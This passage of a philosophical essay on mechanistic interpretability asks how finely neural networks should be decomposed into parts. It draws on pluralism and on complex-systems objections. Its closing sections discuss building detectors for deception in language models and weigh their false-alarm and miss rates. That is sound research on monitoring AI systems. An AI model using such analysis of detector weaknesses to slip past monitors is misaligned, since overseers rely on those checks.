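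McCoy and colleagues report similar structure in seven large language models. They edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. They also fitted the formula to sentences that never had "scientist" as the subject, and it still worked for sentences that did. If the model stored "scientist as subject" as an independent unit, they could not have found its direction from the other sentences.

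A dictionary of whole combinations would need 160 directions for 80 occupations that can each be a subject or an object, while fillers and roles need 82 vectors. Success with new combinations is evidence about grain because it supports the smaller set, which reconstruction alone could not do. It is less helpful for deciding which roles are right. A network that counts positions only from the left would also fit the scheme that counts from both ends, because the formula can ignore the extra information. McCoy and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether networks have this kind of structure, not exactly which version they use.

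### Does pluralism extend beyond nested levels?

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there is one true decomposition. Their argument has these steps:

1. A component of one mechanism can itself be a mechanism with smaller components.
2. No level in this series has a special claim to be mechanistic, or to be more real than the others.
3. Which level matters most depends largely on what researchers want to do.
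4. Researchers should therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and not by whether it mirrors a unique real structure.

The argument works well for levels, because explaining a nerve cell by its ion channels doesn't replace explaining an animal's behaviour by its nerve cells. But someone could accept all of this and still think that each level has only one right set of parts. In Franklin-Hall's terms, pointing to nested levels answers the charge about zooming but not the charge about carving.

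Many decompositions of neural networks don't nest. Latents can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, and a parameter component can span several attention heads while each head takes part in several functions. Earlier, we divided one small matrix into A1 and A2, and also into B1 and B2. Neither pair is made of the other's pieces, so they aren't two levels of one system. Williams and colleagues recommend combining "cross-cutting" models, but their biological example doesn't show that combining them is legitimate.

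We need a separate argument, and the matrix suggests one. With either pair, we can correctly predict what happens if we delete one of its pieces, and the two accounts imply the same result for every experiment. But the inputs a network receives can make one pair the better account. Cross-cutting decompositions can therefore all be true, even though some may explain a particular behaviour better than others.

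Pluralists can also respond to the quarter-neuron example by judging parts by their usefulness. Someone designing a drug needs to know about receptors and would learn nothing helpful from the four lengths, though a surgeon deciding where to cut a nerve might care about lengths instead. Pluralists thus make a separate judgment for each aim rather than applying one rule to all explanations. This means giving up the claim that one grain is best regardless of anyone's purpose, which Franklin-Hall was asking mechanists to justify.

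Researchers choose the question, much as Cummins's definition lets them choose the capacity, but the network determines which answers are correct, so they may not get the components they want. Sharkey and colleagues give an example. Occasionally, a single latent is exactly what a practical task requires. One detected grammatically acceptable sentences more accurately than the dataset's official labels. More often, no small set of latents captures the concept that researchers need. The dictionary may be too small, its training data may be too narrow, or the model may not divide things up as the researchers do.

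### Systems that resist being taken apart

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability as reductionist and argued that complex systems are hard to explain part by part. Philosophers of biology had already debated a similar complaint. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue that mechanistic explanation, by definition, divides a system into parts and locates operations in them, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience do neither. A sequel argues that most complex biological systems violate these requirements because of context and constraints imposed by the whole system.

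Williams and colleagues answer that looking for mechanisms doesn't require breaking a system into its smallest parts or believing that lower levels are more real. This is a good reply to the charge of reductionism, since a mechanism could consist of a few large components. It is a weaker reply to Silberstein and Chemero, because if what every part does depends on all the others, large components will be no easier to separate than small ones.

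Gauderis and colleagues accept part of the complaint. They note that we know every low-level component of a neural network and still find its behaviour opaque. They conclude that the built-in parts are the wrong ones, and they cite a theorem that gives some grounds for optimism. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken into a manageable number of steps, each with only a few inputs. But the theorem is about functions, and it doesn't show that a trained network carries out those steps, that people could understand them, or that there is only one way to choose them.

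Experiments on networks suggest that the answer varies with the behaviour and the strictness of the test. Arora and colleagues found 200 neurons for choosing a verb that passed a test in which the other neurons were held at their average values. Bushnaq and colleagues' 150 subcomponents for predicting "her" failed a stricter test that used adversarial masks. The values of the other neurons could still matter for the verb, because the first test didn't include a search for the most harmful ones.

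### Can a goal choose the grain?

If usefulness is the standard, a definite goal ought to narrow the choice of grain. Although Sharkey and colleagues talk of joints, they also define understanding practically, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other goal.

Editing a model works best with parts narrow enough to change without side effects. A part that responded to every colon would have been too coarse for Bushnaq and colleagues' emoticon edit, though it might be right for changing how the model punctuates. But ordinary training could make the emoticon edit without any decomposition, so a successful edit doesn't require finding the right parts.

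Prediction is even less help in choosing a grain. A perfect copy of the network predicts everything the network will do, at the finest possible grain, but explains nothing. To get a coarser account, we have to limit its length or the time available, and the grain then depends on that limit. It also depends on what we want to predict, since a broad latent may be enough to predict what kind of word comes next but not which word.

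The goal of detecting deception doesn't settle which grain is right, though it seems to favor a coarse one, ideally a single signal that a model is trying to mislead someone. Suppose one broad detector gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless texts but misses an unusual kind of deception. We could replace it with 100 narrow detectors, one for each kind, that each give a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless texts. If their errors are independent, at least one of them will go off on about 10% of harmless texts. Whether the narrow detectors are better depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed deception, which the goal doesn't specify.

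The goal also leaves open what to detect. Williams and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes what deception and lying are, and whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires. A researcher who counts every false statement as deceptive could look for a part that tracks whether a statement is true, but one who thinks deception requires an intention to mislead would also need to find out how the model represents its user's beliefs.
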